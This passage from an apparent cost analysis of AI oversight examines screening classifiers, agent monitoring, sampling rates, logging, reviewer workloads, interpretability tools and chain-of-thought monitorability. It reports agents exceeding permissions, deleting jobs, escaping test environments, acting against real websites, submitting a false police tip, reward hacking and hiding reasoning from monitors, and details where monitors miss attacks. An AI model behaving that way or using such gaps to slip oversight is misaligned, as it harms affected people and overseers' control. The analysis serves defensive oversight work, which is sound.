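OpenAI and Anthropic could report very different overheads even if they used identical checks, because they could run them on different shares of traffic. Suppose a reasoning check uses as much compute as the answer it judges, so that *c*₂ in the formula is 100 percent. Running it on 19 percent of traffic gives roughly OpenAI's peak, and running it on 1 percent gives roughly Anthropic's figure. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute its checks use or how much traffic reaches them.

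If a third of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to serving customers, a screening overhead of 1 percent would cost about $33 million for the quarter, or 0.3 percent of the whole bill. An overhead of 23.7 percent would cost about $780 million, or 8 percent. The lower figure covers only screening for weapons content. Screening for cyberattacks and self-harm as well would cost more, though not necessarily in proportion, because extra probes add very little compute and one large classifier may be able to judge several topics.

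### What cheap checks miss

The main risk of a cascade is that the second check never sees what the first one clears. If the first check clears a share *m*₁ of harmful requests, and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those that reach it, then

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

With *m*₁ at 20 percent and *m*₂ at 5 percent, the cascade misses 24 percent. A perfect second check would lower that only to 20 percent.

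Cheap screening can miss most attacks from sources outside its training data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared LightGBM, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and relies mostly on how often words and phrases appear, with Gemma 2B, a small language model. LightGBM costs $2.77 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for Gemma. It did almost as well as Gemma on attacks from sources that appeared in its training data. But on attacks from five sources that were not in the training data, LightGBM and a simple keyword filter together wrongly cleared 2,307 of 3,196, or 72 percent.

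Adding a stronger classifier as a second stage caught only 397 of the unfamiliar attacks that LightGBM had missed. LightGBM never passed on most of the others because it had classified them as safe with high confidence. The cascade still missed about 60 percent of the attacks, while the stronger classifier missed 2.5 percent when used alone. The researchers estimate that the cascade saved $3.22 per million requests. That saving is trivial for a frontier developer and doesn't justify missing more than half of the unfamiliar attacks.

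A probe uses much richer information than word counts, so it should handle unfamiliar prompts better, but it has a milder form of the same weakness. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on another. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their simplest probe scored 73.5 when tested on prompts from the collection it was trained on and 53.3 on prompts from a different one. Their most elaborate probe fell from 84.5 to 72.9. They warn that probes can fail silently on new kinds of harm, because a harmful request that a probe clears triggers no alert.

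A smaller model is sometimes the safer choice. On another test set, made up of altered versions of familiar attacks, LightGBM beat the larger Gemma 2B by a wide margin. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes does better than its strongest classifier alone, because the first check clears harmless requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. They caution that this may not hold against attackers, who need only find requests that the weaker check reliably clears.

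A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the first check's threshold, so that it passes more traffic to the second. Anthropic did this with its cascade of two classifiers, setting the threshold so that the small one passed on the vast majority of known attacks. As a result, the large classifier had to examine about 10 percent of traffic, almost all of it harmless. In the earlier example, raising *p* from 5 to 20 percent would raise the overhead from 2.6 to 10.1 percent. A very low overhead can therefore result from either an excellent first check or a threshold that lets too much harmful traffic through.

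To estimate how many harmful requests the first check misses, a developer could send a random sample of cleared requests to the second check. If the second check adds 50 percent overhead to each request it screens, sampling 1 percent of cleared traffic would add about half a percentage point to the total overhead. But harmful requests are rare, so results would come slowly. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are harmful and the first check wrongly clears 20 of them. The sample would include one of these missed requests about every five days, or about 18 in three months.

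## The cost of watching agents, keeping logs and reviewing alerts

Monitoring an agent means checking its actions as well as its text. The monitor has to assess those actions in context, because a command that deletes files may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. It can do this before each action runs or afterwards from the logs.

### Checking first or reading afterwards

When a developer checks an agent's actions before they run, the system executes a tool call, such as a command or a web request, only if it passes the check. Anthropic added a check like this in August 2026, after its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the tool call,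 ends the task and alerts a person.

The compute cost depends on the size of the classifier, as it does for chat, but delays and false alarms add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in five hours and each check takes three seconds. The checks add ten minutes of waiting, about 3 percent of the task's duration. If the check wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions, it interrupts about 18 percent of tasks (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). At 1 percent, it interrupts 87 percent. A developer can reduce these interruptions by checking only the risky actions. If those are a tenth of the total, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent interrupts only 2 percent of tasks.

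Asking a person to approve each action saves compute but tires the person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time many stop reviewing them closely. Users can also turn the requests off and let the agent act freely, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Its newer "auto mode" uses classifiers to make these decisions, which takes more compute but saves users' time.

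Offline monitoring means reading the record of what agents did afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A second model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity, then people judge whether it is a real concern and decide how to respond. This doesn't delay the agents, and a false alarm takes up only the reviewer's time, but any harm has already happened by the time the model flags it.

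Offline monitoring also lets a developer choose how much to read. If *q* is the share of activity that the monitor reads and *c* is the cost of reading all of it, as a percentage of the agents' own compute, then

overhead = *q* × *c*

A model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time, so reading a transcript usually takes less chip time than producing it. If *c* is 20 percent, reading a quarter of the activity would add 5 percent to the agents' compute, the same overhead that the earlier example assumed for internal agents. Those agents used 10 of the developer's 100 units of compute, so reading everything they did would take 2 units. For a company with Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $200 million a quarter.

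Checks that run during training may also teach the model to evade them, because the model loses its reward when a check ends a task. Anthropic modified its new classifier to avoid this before using it in training. In the meantime, it paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. Some were still paused at the end of August.

### How much agent activity Anthropic covers

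Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running inside the company at once, according to measurements it published in September 2026. Its August risk report explains how much of this kind of activity its offline monitors read. The rates below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report on ai.rud.is. "Agent software" means the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through a task.

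| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output from common agent software, when the model reasons before answering | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 100% |
| Other output of this kind that shows signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, input and output | 0.2% |
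| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the tokens from agent software reach the Opus 4.8 monitor at some point. The low rates at the bottom of the table matter more because, according to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2 percent.

Sampling at such a low rate can show how common a behaviour is, but it will usually miss a rare one. If an agent misbehaves in *n* transcripts and the sampling rate is *q*, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the monitor would have a 2 percent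 chance of reading at least one of ten such transcripts, and there would have to be about 350 of them for an even chance. At 25 percent, three would be enough. But raising the rate from 0.2 to 25 percent also makes the monitor 125 times as expensive to run on that traffic, which would increase its overhead in the example above from 0.04 to 5 percent.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all agent activity and that there are simple ways to disable it, which it describes only in an unpublished version of the report. Better sampling wouldn't fix these weaknesses. A staff member from METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Three weeks of one person's time costs almost nothing compared with the compute, so tests like this look like very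 good value.

In one incident in the report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

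The rates in the table describe the system as of mid-July. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

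### How long harm goes unnoticed

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appears to describe the same case, without naming the police, as an example of Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases in that report had minimal real-world impact.

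In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Each delay includes the time the company took to notice and the time it took to tell anyone. Spending on monitoring can shorten only the first. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, which would let outsiders separate the two.

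The sampling rate limits how quickly a monitor can detect a mistake. If an agent makes the same mistake once a day and the monitor reads 0.2 percent of transcripts, it will take 500 days on average to read one containing the mistake. At 25 percent, it will take four days on average. A check before each action could stop the first mistake, if the check recognised it. For mistakes that cannot be undone, such as sending a form to the police, this is a strong reason to accept the delay the check adds.

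Anthropic's security-test incidents went unnoticed for even longer. According to Anthropic, one from January 2026 surfaced only in August, and a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the search eventually covered 481 million. In a review of the August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz used the incidents to question one of its main arguments, that Anthropic's monitoring would probably reveal a model that was going badly wrong. Anthropic had overlooked attacks on real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

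A monitor on a large training run can recover its cost by catching a single problem early, because the developer loses less compute. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. It went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training. If it had noticed after 30 days, it would have had to choose between losing a month of training and keeping a model with a known fault.

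### What logs cost

Suppose a developer's models process ten trillion tokens a day. A token of English text is about four characters long, and each character takes one byte, so the text fills 40 terabytes a day, or 14,600 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing all of it for a year would cost about $4.4 million. That is about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

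The real cost would be higher, because developers keep backup copies, index the text so that staff can search it, and record details such as the time and the account. But even at ten times the estimate, logs would cost about 0.1 percent as much as compute. The estimate covers only text, and storing activations as well would take far more space.

Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. If a monitor costs 50 cents per million tokens (another assumption), reading one day's text would cost $5 million, more than storing a year's text for a year. Reading every day's text would cost about $1.8 billion a year. A developer that can't afford to read all its logs can still afford to store them and search them later if something goes wrong.

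For eleven months, one setting at Anthropic mistakenly disabled both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of what those classifiers flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The error affected about 50,000 contractors who rate the models' answers. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it still had. Apart from deliberate tests, this flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $3 per million tokens, checking all 133 million exchanges would cost about $800,000. A developer can only run such a check if it has kept the text, so it should store transcripts separately from any system that the same setting could switch off.

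For many developers, privacy limits logging more than storage costs do. Some business customers insist that a developer keep none of their data, but Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks look harmless until someone compares many requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or access keys only by making such comparisons, and some heavily regulated customers may leave over the change. In the example above, storing 30 days of text would cost about $360,000 a year, so losing one large customer could easily cost more. Anthropic is also testing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service in public beta that lets it detect misuse while keeping its promise not to retain customers' data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

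The law can also set a minimum for logging. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to record events automatically. Their providers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Privacy law, however, limits how long companies may keep personal data. At the prices above, storing six months of text would cost about $2.2 million a year, which would barely affect a frontier developer's budget.

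### What reviewers cost

Suppose a developer's 30,000 agents take 100 million actions a day, or about one every 26 seconds per agent. If the monitor raises 10,000 alerts a day and each takes a person six minutes to review, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Agents also work at weekends, so the developer would need about 175 employees, each working five days a week, to have 125 at work every day. At an assumed $150,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost about $26 million a year.

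Nearly all of these alerts would be false, so the number of reviewers rises in proportion to the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate per action | Alerts a day | Reviewers at work each day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 12 or 13 | $2.6m |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 125 | $26m |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,250 | $260m |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | $2.6bn |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would be fairly good for many classifiers, the developer would need 17,500 people to review alerts. Cutting the rate from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent would save more than $230 million a year, which could pay for a lot of compute for a better monitor.

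False alarms also make reviewers worse at their jobs. If 10 of the day's 100 million actions are harmful and the monitor flags 8 of them, then one alert in 1,250 is real. A reviewer who handles 80 alerts a day will see a real one about once every 16 working days, and may by then be dismissing alerts out of habit.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments for training its models faster than it could check them, and people had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert, which should help but will probably also slow each review.

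A second model can sort the alerts before people see them. At the assumed pay, six minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $7.50. Having a model read a 50,000-token transcript costs 25 cents at $5 per million tokens. Running the model on 10,000 alerts a day would cost $2,500, and if it discarded 90 percent of them, it would save about $67,500 a day in wages.

Anthropic uses a filter like this, which is why its reviewers see only about 50 transcripts a week. But they would also see few transcripts if the filter discarded real attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of agents doing harm. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had independently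 flagged, which would be weak evidence that the monitor works if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI asks companies to publish the success rate at each stage, because an attack has to get through all of them before anyone responds:

share of attacks caught = share read × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share that reviewers escalate

Suppose a monitor reads 25 percent of activity and flags 90 percent of the attacks it reads. A filter then keeps 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of what reaches them. The developer catches 16 percent of attacks. A perfect filter would raise that only to 20 percent, whereas reading all activity would raise it to 65 percent. With these numbers, the developer should spend its next dollar on reading more transcripts. Reading all of them would require four times as many reviewers, unless the developer also improved the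 monitor.

People also have to look at records that never set off an alert. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, describes a long task in which agents wrote their concerns in a shared notebook that nobody opened for three days because the automated scores looked fine. Spot checks by a few experienced staff would cost little and could catch problems like this one.

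### The rule of thumb in ordinary software

Companies that run websites and apps have paid for observability for much longer than AI developers have. Their best-known spending rule comes from Charity Majors, co-founder of Honeycomb, which sells observability tools. In *How Much Should My Observability Stack Cost?* (2021), Majors advised spending 20 to 30 percent as much on observability as on infrastructure, meaning the servers and cloud services that run the software. Majors drew the figure from experience, conversations with other engineers and a couple of informal Twitter polls, and admitted that it was not "based on any particular science".

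The rule spread anyway, and journalists and investors began to quote it as an expert finding. In Honeycomb's *How Much Should I Be Spending On Observability?* (2025), Majors repeated that the rule rested on "absolutely no data" and lowered it to 15 to 25 percent. Analysts had said that a large, disciplined company should be able to manage on 10 percent, but Majors was still looking for evidence of one that did. Majors has a commercial interest in high spending. Most of the examples also come from medium-sized companies because, according to Majors, large ones rarely reveal what they pay.

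Majors also warns against applying the percentage to large budgets. A company with a $100,000 infrastructure bill probably spends at least $20,000 on observability, but one with a $100 million bill shouldn't be spending $20 million. Anthropic's compute bill is running at about 400 times that $100 million. Spending 15 to 25 percent of it on observability would come to between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

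The rule also fits AI developers badly because their computers do a different kind of work. An ordinary web request takes very little computing, but it can pass through dozens of programs that each record what they did. Majors cites Gartner research showing that more than half of observability spending goes to logs. A language model does an enormous amount of computing for every few bytes of text it produces, and most of the cost of monitoring it comes from using other models to read that text.

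Majors's warning about hidden costs applies to AI developers. One manager boasted to Majors of spending 1 to 3 percent on observability, but had left out $80,000 a month for the servers that held the logs and two or three extra engineers at $250,000 to $300,000 a year each. Together those came to between $1.5 million and $1.9 million a year. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it reports only the overhead of its classifiers and leaves out the people who build them and review their alerts.

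AI developers also run ordinary software, including websites, billing systems and the programs that manage their computing clusters. If this software made up 5 percent of a developer's infrastructure bill, spending 15 to 25 percent of that amount on observability would add about 1 percent to the whole bill.

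## The cost of interpretability tooling and readable reasoning

Transcripts record what a model wrote and did, but the same text can come from very different internal processes. A developer can learn more by buying tools that read the model's activations. It can also keep the reasoning a model writes before answering informative enough for a monitor to use. The developer pays for readable reasoning through a larger inference bill, not a separate budget line.

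### Splitting activations into features

A model's activations at any layer are a list of numbers. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated concepts, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for just one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) calls these concepts features and gives the example of one that responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the mixture apart. It turns a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

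*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

*W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are weights learned in training. The function σ sets every feature below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

(size of *x* − *x̂*)² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

where λ sets how heavily each active feature counts against the result. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each activation accurately with few features, often 10 to 100 out of more than 100,000. Nobody tells it which features to look for, so it can turn up concepts that the researchers did not expect. It also means that somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

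### Making one, and where the money goes

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind built a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models. The project is more than two years old, but few developers have published this much detail about their costs.

The engineers first ran the models over billions of tokens of text and saved the activations at three places in each layer. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for one place in one layer. In total, the engineers saved about 20 pebibytes. Storing that much would cost about $560,000 a month at the $25 per terabyte per month assumed earlier for logs.

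Training an autoencoder with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. The team released more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions with different values of λ. If all of them had been this size and a chip-hour cost $2, training would have cost about $780,000, the same as six weeks of storage.

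Running the model over the text takes up a small part of the chip time. By the usual rules of thumb for counting operations, one pass of the 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training three of these autoencoders, and that pass produces the data for all the autoencoders.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They must have assumed cheap disks, because at the prices used here, a fresh pass would cost about $1,300, and storing the output from one place in the model for 100 days would cost about $9,000. Storage still made sense for a team that kept retraining autoencoders with new settings, but a developer that needs only one set of autoencoders might do better generating activations as it goes.

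Labelling features is cheap if a language model does it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, showed a model some passages that activated a feature and some that did not, and asked it to explain the difference. They then tested the explanation by having a model use it to sort a shuffled set of passages. The first Gemma Scope had more than 30 million features. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per feature and 50 cents per million tokens, labelling them all would cost $75,000. At five minutes per feature, people would need 2.5 million hours.

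Staff probably cost more than any of this. *Gemma Scope* has ten authors. If each had spent half a year on it, at an assumed $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, their time would have cost $2.5 million.

### The share of training compute

Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope took about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues say it used more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020.

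The 15 percent figure leaves out the compute that a larger model used to produce training material for Gemma 2 9B. Including it would lower the share. The suite also covers a 2-billion-parameter model and some layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights in a model multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. If the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on at least as many tokens as the 9-billion one, the suite took less than 4 percent of the compute used to train those two models. Final training runs took about 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute in Denain and Wu's estimates, so a suite that used 15 percent as much compute as a final run would take 1.4 to 3.4 percent of R&D compute.

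Most of that 15 percent paid for variety. Suppose a model has *L* layers and *d* activations per layer, which gives it about 12*Ld*² weights. An autoencoder with *M* features has about 2*dM* weights. If a developer trains *k* autoencoders per layer on *t* tokens each, and trained the model itself on *T* tokens, then

share of training compute = (*k* / 6) × (*M* / *d*) × (*t* / *T*)

With one autoencoder at each of the three places in a layer, 37 times as many features as activations, and 8 billion training tokens against the model's 8 trillion, the share is 0.5 × 37 × 0.001, or just under 2 percent. These are roughly the proportions of Gemma 2 9B and its wide autoencoders. Outside researchers benefit from a library with many sizes and settings, but a developer inspecting its own model may need only one set.

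Under this formula, the share need not grow with the model. The number of layers cancels out, and training the model on more text lowers the share unless the autoencoders also need more text. But a larger model may well represent more concepts, and finding them would take more features.

The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first suite, and training more than a trillion weights. Google DeepMind has not said how much compute this took. If each weight was trained on 8 billion tokens, and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion, the suite would have used about 2 percent as much compute as training that one model. The true figure could easily be several times higher, since this estimate leaves out test runs and discarded versions.

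Some of this work can be reused from one version of a model to the next. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by adjusting the ones they had trained on the original versions.

### Why activations cannot be kept like text

A developer can keep all of its text, but activations take up far too much space for that. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer produces 2 megabytes of activations per token, half a million times the 4 bytes needed for the token's text. The table applies this to the earlier example of a developer that processes ten trillion tokens a day, assuming that each active feature takes 6 bytes to record (4 to identify it and 2 for its strength).

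| What the developer keeps | Bytes per token | Cost of storing a year's traffic for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | $4.4 million |
| 10 active features in one layer | 60 | $66 million |
| 100 active features in one layer | 600 | $660 million |
| All activations in one layer | 20,000 | $22 billion |
| All activations in 100 layers | 2,000,000 | $2.2 trillion |

The last figure is about 55 times Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. But a developer can usually recreate the activations by running the same model over the saved text, which costs cents for a suspicious transcript of 50,000 tokens. This works only if the developer has kept that exact version of the model, so old weights belong in the incident archive along with the logs.

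### Tracing how a model reached an answer

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. To find out, researchers use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but are trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's processing steps instead of their own input. If they hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which move information between tokens, the links between features in different transcoders become simple sums. They can then calculate how much each early feature contributed to a later one and draw a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

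Cross-layer transcoders give smaller, clearer graphs because each feature can affect every later layer directly, but their costs also climb fastest. A 25-layer model has 325 pairs of layers, counting each layer with itself, and a 100-layer model has 5,050. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, which made the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers instead of its square, but the number of weights still grows with the square. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger ones, they trained a separate transcoder for each layer and a component that spans just four layers.

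### What the tools have delivered

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, training safer models and identifying a model's secrets. The work on secrets comes closest to a pre-release audit, in which researchers look for knowledge or goals that do not appear in a model's answers. But McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether autoencoders can establish that a model is planning to deceive or pursuing a hidden goal. They also list the problem of finding tasks on which to compare autoencoders with simpler methods.

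The compute needed to use the tools in an audit is affordable. Suppose the auditors examine 10,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, running the model over them costs $2,500. For a model like Gemma 2 9B, a wide autoencoder adds about 5 percent to the compute at each place it reads, so reading one place in each of the 42 layers would roughly triple the cost, to about $8,000. A month's work by two researchers would cost about ten times that.

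Running the whole set on live traffic isn't feasible because it would triple the cost of serving customers. But these autoencoders calculate each feature separately, so a developer can calculate only the feature it cares about, for no more than the cost of a live probe. An expensive suite could therefore show a developer what to watch for, and monitoring for it would then be nearly free.

Whether this justifies the suite depends on what examples the developer has. With enough labelled examples of a harm, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, engineers can train a probe directly and skip the autoencoder. The suite is better for finding problems that nobody has examples of. That might be very useful for a deceptive model, but this use also has the least evidence behind it.

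The tools also have known faults. Researchers have no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. Autoencoders miss some features entirely, and a model predicts text less well when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. An audit that finds nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that the model has no alarming features.

Google DeepMind's priorities have shifted. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" (SAE means sparse autoencoder) and more interested in tracing large models and in practical jobs such as debugging strange behaviour. This is hardly a cut in spending, since the second suite was much larger than the first. But it suggests that additional money should go to people who use the existing tools on real models and check whether a probe or a careful reading of the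 transcript would have found the same thing.

### Paying for readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it like any other text and sometimes finds an explicit plan to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, described this method as promising but imperfect and recommended investing in it alongside others. It also warned that the ability to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

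Measuring readability costs little. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that any capable model can use to score reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored high on difficult problems in 2025. The test covers only a model's ordinary behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need to test separately for deliberate evasion.

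Keeping the reasoning readable can cost far more. A large model may solve a problem with little writing, while a smaller one reaches the same answer by reasoning at greater length. The smaller model leaves more for a monitor to check, but may use more compute overall. OpenAI calls this extra inference the "monitorability tax". If the smaller model is *s* times smaller and writes *r* times as many tokens, then roughly

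monitorability tax = *r* / *s* − 1

If a model a third the size of the large one used three times as many tokens, there would be no tax. At 3.6 times as many, the tax would be 20 percent, and at six times, 100 percent. (These ratios are invented.) The monitor would also have more to read. If reading the large model's reasoning added 5 percent to that model's cost, reading 3.6 times as much would add 18 percent of the same cost. With the large model's cost set at 100, the total including monitoring would rise from 105 to 138, or by 31 percent.

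A 20 percent tax on everything Anthropic served in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $660 million, if serving took a third of its compute. That is 20 times the cost of screening requests at 1 percent overhead. Applying the tax only to a tenth of the work, such as agents with access to sensitive systems, would have cost $66 million. None of this spending would appear as monitoring in the accounts. For the hardest tasks, smaller models may not be good enough however long they reason, in which case the developer would have to give up some capability.

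### Will the tax keep buying anything?

OpenAI's evidence has become less encouraging over 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that several frontier models were poor at controlling what their chains of thought revealed, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. In two families of open-weight models, the larger ones had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with further training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning. The findings on model size and reasoning length both favour the trade behind the monitorability tax, which is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer.

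OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives contrary evidence on training. It found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. It also found that models can do more without written reasoning after some architecture changes and as the base model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) falls. OpenAI calls its measures of control and of ability without written reasoning imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

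Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better, but *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that these improvements consistently let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Next year's small model may therefore be able to skip written reasoning that this year's needs. A developer paying the tax would then have to choose a still smaller model or accept less information for the same money.

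The choice of architecture can impose a similar cost. Suppose a new design matched the old one's performance with 20 percent less compute, but did more of its reasoning internally. A developer that kept the old design for the sake of its monitors would use 25 percent more compute than a competitor that switched. Some of this may already be happening. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, quotes the company's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, reports more broadly that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening.

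Training might restore some readability at a lower cost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for making the model's own output easier to predict. The stage doesn't involve a monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, in one case because of training against a monitor, and it improved all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning.

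A developer would pay for that stage once per model but pays the monitorability tax on every answer. If the stage took 1 percent of a $400 million training run, it would cost $4 million, compared with $660 million a quarter for the 20 percent tax. At that price, the stage is worth trying even if it often fails. However, a frontier model trained to be informative about its answers could still leave out a motive that the answers don't reveal.

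The case for tools that read activations grows stronger as written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes OpenAI as relying on chain-of-thought monitoring without other techniques that look inside the model, though now investing more in a mix of alternatives. The commentary expresses doubt that these will be ready in time. A developer can train a set of autoencoders in days, but its researchers need much longer to learn which findings they can trust. If it waits until written reasoning stops being useful, it will start too late.

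## What process plants spend on instruments

Companies that build refineries and chemical plants have tracked the cost of instruments for more than sixty years. In these plants, instrumentation means the sensors, displays and recorders that show operators what is happening inside the pipes and vessels. Engineers usually budget for it together with controls, the valves and computers that act on the readings. The best-known textbook range for the combined cost is 2 to 12 percent of the cost of building a plant (whether such a range suits an AI developer is discussed with the proposals for a fixed share). This money helps plants make a good product cheaply as well as prevent accidents, and the textbooks don't separate the spending by purpose.

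### How engineers price a plant

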